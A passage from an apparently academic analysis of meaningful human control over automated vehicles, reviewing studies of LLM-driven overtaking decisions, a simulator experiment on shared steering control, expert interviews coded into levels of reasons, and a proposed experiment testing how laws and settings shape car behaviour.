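| The same, with separate branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the human reasons, the models never overtook, even when told to reason step by step or in branches, so the added text made the difference. It is less clear which part of the text mattered, because the researchers always supplied all 13 categories together. In the same text, they also told the models to put avoiding physical harm first and to weigh the other reasons, including legality, against each other. A model might overtake because it was allowed to weigh the law against other reasons, and not because it responded to the cyclist's comfort or the passenger's time.

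The researchers then chose GPT-4.1 with separate branches, the configuration that best matched the experts' preference for overtaking. They added an oncoming car and varied the time to a possible collision, whether another car was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had followed the cyclist, and whether the model had to keep its explanation short. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times.

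In the study's statistical model, the chance of overtaking was 12.4% in the starting case, where a collision was 1.7 seconds away, nobody was behind, the passenger was not in a hurry, and the explanation could be any length. With a collision 8.5 seconds away instead, the chance rose to 74.3%. A car waiting behind raised it from 12.4% to 34.9%, while a passenger in a hurry lowered it to 5.6%. The time spent behind the cyclist made no significant difference.

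The model responded sensibly to danger, which is a reason that everyone shares. It responded to the passenger's hurry in the wrong direction, and did not respond to the delay meant to represent the cyclist's discomfort and the driver's impatience. Requiring a short explanation had the largest effect, cutting the chance of overtaking to 0.2%, although this requirement is nobody's reason for driving one way or the other. A manufacturer could change how its cars drive by shortening their explanations, perhaps without realising it.

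These results may not hold for newer models. The researchers left out models such as GPT-5.2 because of cost and access, although the method would work with them. Newer models would not fix another gap in the design. Every scene had the same double line, so nobody knows whether the models would have crossed a broken line to overtake without the extra reasons. They may have stayed behind because of the law or because they were cautious about overtaking in general.

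### Steering and the feeling of control

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* tested 24 people, aged 23 to 36 and recruited from the Delft student and research community, in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car kept to 50 km/h and repeatedly overtook slower traffic. In each automated trial, it steered towards a motorcyclist it had supposedly failed to detect, so the participant had to intervene.

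Participants tried two kinds of automation, with four trials of each. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation push on the steering wheel at the same time. In traded control, the automation yields completely when the driver pushes hard enough, and gradually takes over again when she stops. After each trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, felt responsible, and thought the car understood their intentions.

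The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and measurements such as reaction time and steering force. They confirmed only one, which was that drivers felt less understood by the car the more they and the automation pushed against each other. That result is fairly secure, since its p-value of 0.001 would survive a strict correction for testing 15 predictions. Another link was significant but opposite to the prediction, with people who reacted later feeling more in control. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed weaker links.

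The study examined only the driver's reasons, at the most proximal level, and measured whether drivers felt understood rather than whether the automation tracked their reasons. The automation followed a recorded path and never adapted to anyone, so drivers who felt understood were responding to a path that happened to suit them. A car that fits a driver's wishes by coincidence would fail the tracking condition as soon as she wanted something else. Researchers could detect this by changing the driver's goal between trials, for instance by asking her to overtake quickly in one and leave plenty of room in the next.

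Participants' sense of responsibility was also a poor indicator of their control. They rated their responsibility fairly high with both kinds of automation, after the researchers had told them that they needed to intervene when the car behaved unsafely. Suryana, whose dissertation includes this experiment, concludes that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events, but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The claim about tracking rests largely on the single confirmed link.

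### Four levels in place of a continuous order

These studies often sort reasons into Michon's strategic, tactical and operational levels, with a moral or normative level above them. This scheme suits engineers, but Michon devised his levels only for the driver's task.

The 13 categories came from interviews about the cyclist. Suryana and his co-authors approached 35 people, and 18 took part, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. Before describing the cyclist, the interviewer asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre and why, and the researchers sorted the answers into the four levels. No new category appeared after the fourteenth interview, which suggests that the interviews covered most of what such experts would say.

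Members of the team first sorted the answers independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. One pair of coders reached 0.77 for the moral level, and another pair reached 0.62 for the tactical level. Agreement was only 0.11 to 0.22 for the strategic level and 0.00 to 0.18 for the operational level. The team then discussed the differences until everyone agreed, which produced a consistent list, but another team might well reach a different consensus. If trained researchers with the same definitions cannot agree on which reasons are strategic, engineers are unlikely to do better.

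Some of the disagreement probably comes from the levels themselves. Suryana observes that efficiency is strategic in choosing a route but tactical in overtaking. The original scale could handle this, since it ranks reasons relative to a particular behaviour. With four fixed levels, the coder has to assign efficiency to one level or several, and safety ends up in all four.

The moral level combines laws, social expectations and moral values. When a law forbids a swerve that would save a life, obeying the law and saving the life are reasons on the same level, so the classification cannot show that one is more distant. The classification also has no separate level for engineers' reasons, so it does not distinguish a driver's wish for a smooth stop from a designer's decision about how hard the car should brake.

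The definitions also mix two kinds of reason. Following Veluwenkamp, Suryana says that "reasons" in the interviews means normative reasons, but then defines strategic, tactical and operational reasons as "motivations or intentions".

Suryana presents the interviews as evidence for the scale. Experts linked normative reasons mostly to distant groups such as policymakers and the public. They linked the other levels more closely to people near the car. However, the coding instructions described normative reasons as typically coming from institutions or society and strategic reasons as usually belonging to the driver, and coders considered whose reason it was when they chose a level. They would therefore have found some link between level and person regardless of what the experts said.

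### Whether anyone has tested the order

In the interviews, Suryana and his co-authors came closest to ranking reasons when they asked the experts whose intentions mattered most in the cyclist scenario. One expert refused to answer, arguing that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter, not preferences. Of the other 17, 12 put the cyclist first and five put the policymaker first. Ten put the passenger last and seven put the policymaker last.

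This is a ranking by importance. If anything, it suggests that importance and proximity are unrelated, because Mecacci and colleagues consider vulnerable road users about as proximal as drivers, but the experts ranked the cyclist highest and the passenger lowest. But the question described the cyclist as concerned about safety and the passenger as having an important meeting, so the experts may have been comparing safety with punctuality rather than the two people.

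None of these studies tests whether one reason is closer to a car's behaviour than another, or changes a law, a regulator's aim or a social value to see whether cars behave differently. The Tesla interviews and the simulator experiment cover only drivers. The supervision framework includes a policymaker, but with a fixed preference, and CARE-Drive includes legality in its list of reasons but never changes the law. Suryana limits the dissertation's empirical analyses to safety because evaluating every reason at once would not be feasible.

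### An experiment on the order of reasons

According to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, complex reasons affect behaviour only through more proximal ones, which makes their order testable. If a law affects a car only through a setting that its manufacturer chose, changing the law but not the setting should make no difference to how the car behaves, while changing the setting but not the law should. Researchers could apply this test to any two reasons, as the table shows.

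| Change the supposedly nearer reason only | Change the supposedly more distant reason only | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes | No change | The supposed order is right |
| Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes | Each has its own influence, so this test does not rank them |
| No change | Behaviour changes | The order may be the reverse |
| No change | No change | The car responds to neither, at least in this situation |

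The cyclist scenario would suit such an experiment. Researchers could vary four reasons, with two versions of each. The law could ban all crossing of the line or allow it for passing a very slow cyclist, as one of Suryana's experts said British law does. The manufacturer's setting could permit or forbid crossing. The passenger could be in a hurry or not, and could ask the car to pass now or to stay behind. That makes 16 combinations. The line should look the same in all of them, so that an effect of its appearance isn't mistaken for an effect of the law.

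With 30 runs of each combination, as in CARE-Drive, an overtaking rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With 200 runs it would be about 3.5, which is small enough to detect moderate effects. The researchers should also record how far the car stays from the cyclist, because the order of reasons may differ between overtaking and keeping distance. Before the runs, people outside the team should rank the four reasons using the published descriptions of the scale, because the scale gives a testable prediction only if they can agree on the ranking.

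The result would probably depend on the car's software. In a car with conventional software, the law should matter only through the setting, but it might also matter directly in a car that looks up traffic laws and interprets them with a language model. The law would then be more distant in the first car but not clearly so in the second, although the legislators' reasons were the same in both.

Laws usually affect a car through people, whom a simulator test of software alone would leave out. The experiment therefore also needs engineers from outside the research team, who receive either the old or the new law and decide how to set the car. Their decisions would show whether the wider system responds to legislators, even if the car has no access to the law.

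Researchers could test whether engineers respond to a regulator's rule or to her reason for it by keeping the ban and changing its explanation. They would tell some engineers that the line is there because a dip in the road hides oncoming traffic, and others that it is left over from finished roadworks. If the engineers responded only to the rule, both groups should choose the same settings. If they responded to its purpose, those who knew about the dip should allow fewer exceptions.

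Society's reasons are harder to vary because researchers can't create a new social norm for an experiment, but they could use existing differences between places. One of Suryana's experts said that Dutch cyclists usually keep going unless a pedestrian clearly commits to crossing, while the same behaviour might seem improper in California. A survey of residents in each place could establish whether this is true. Engineers would then receive one of the two sets of survey results and configure a car for the same crossing, with the traffic law and the passenger's wishes unchanged.

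A small study could start with CARE-Drive's public code. Researchers could give the model one reason at a time, replace the double line with a broken one, and include a control prompt of the same length with no relevant reasons. This would be much cheaper than recruiting engineers and would show which reasons change the software's decisions, though not whether a change in the law would ever lead to a change in the software.
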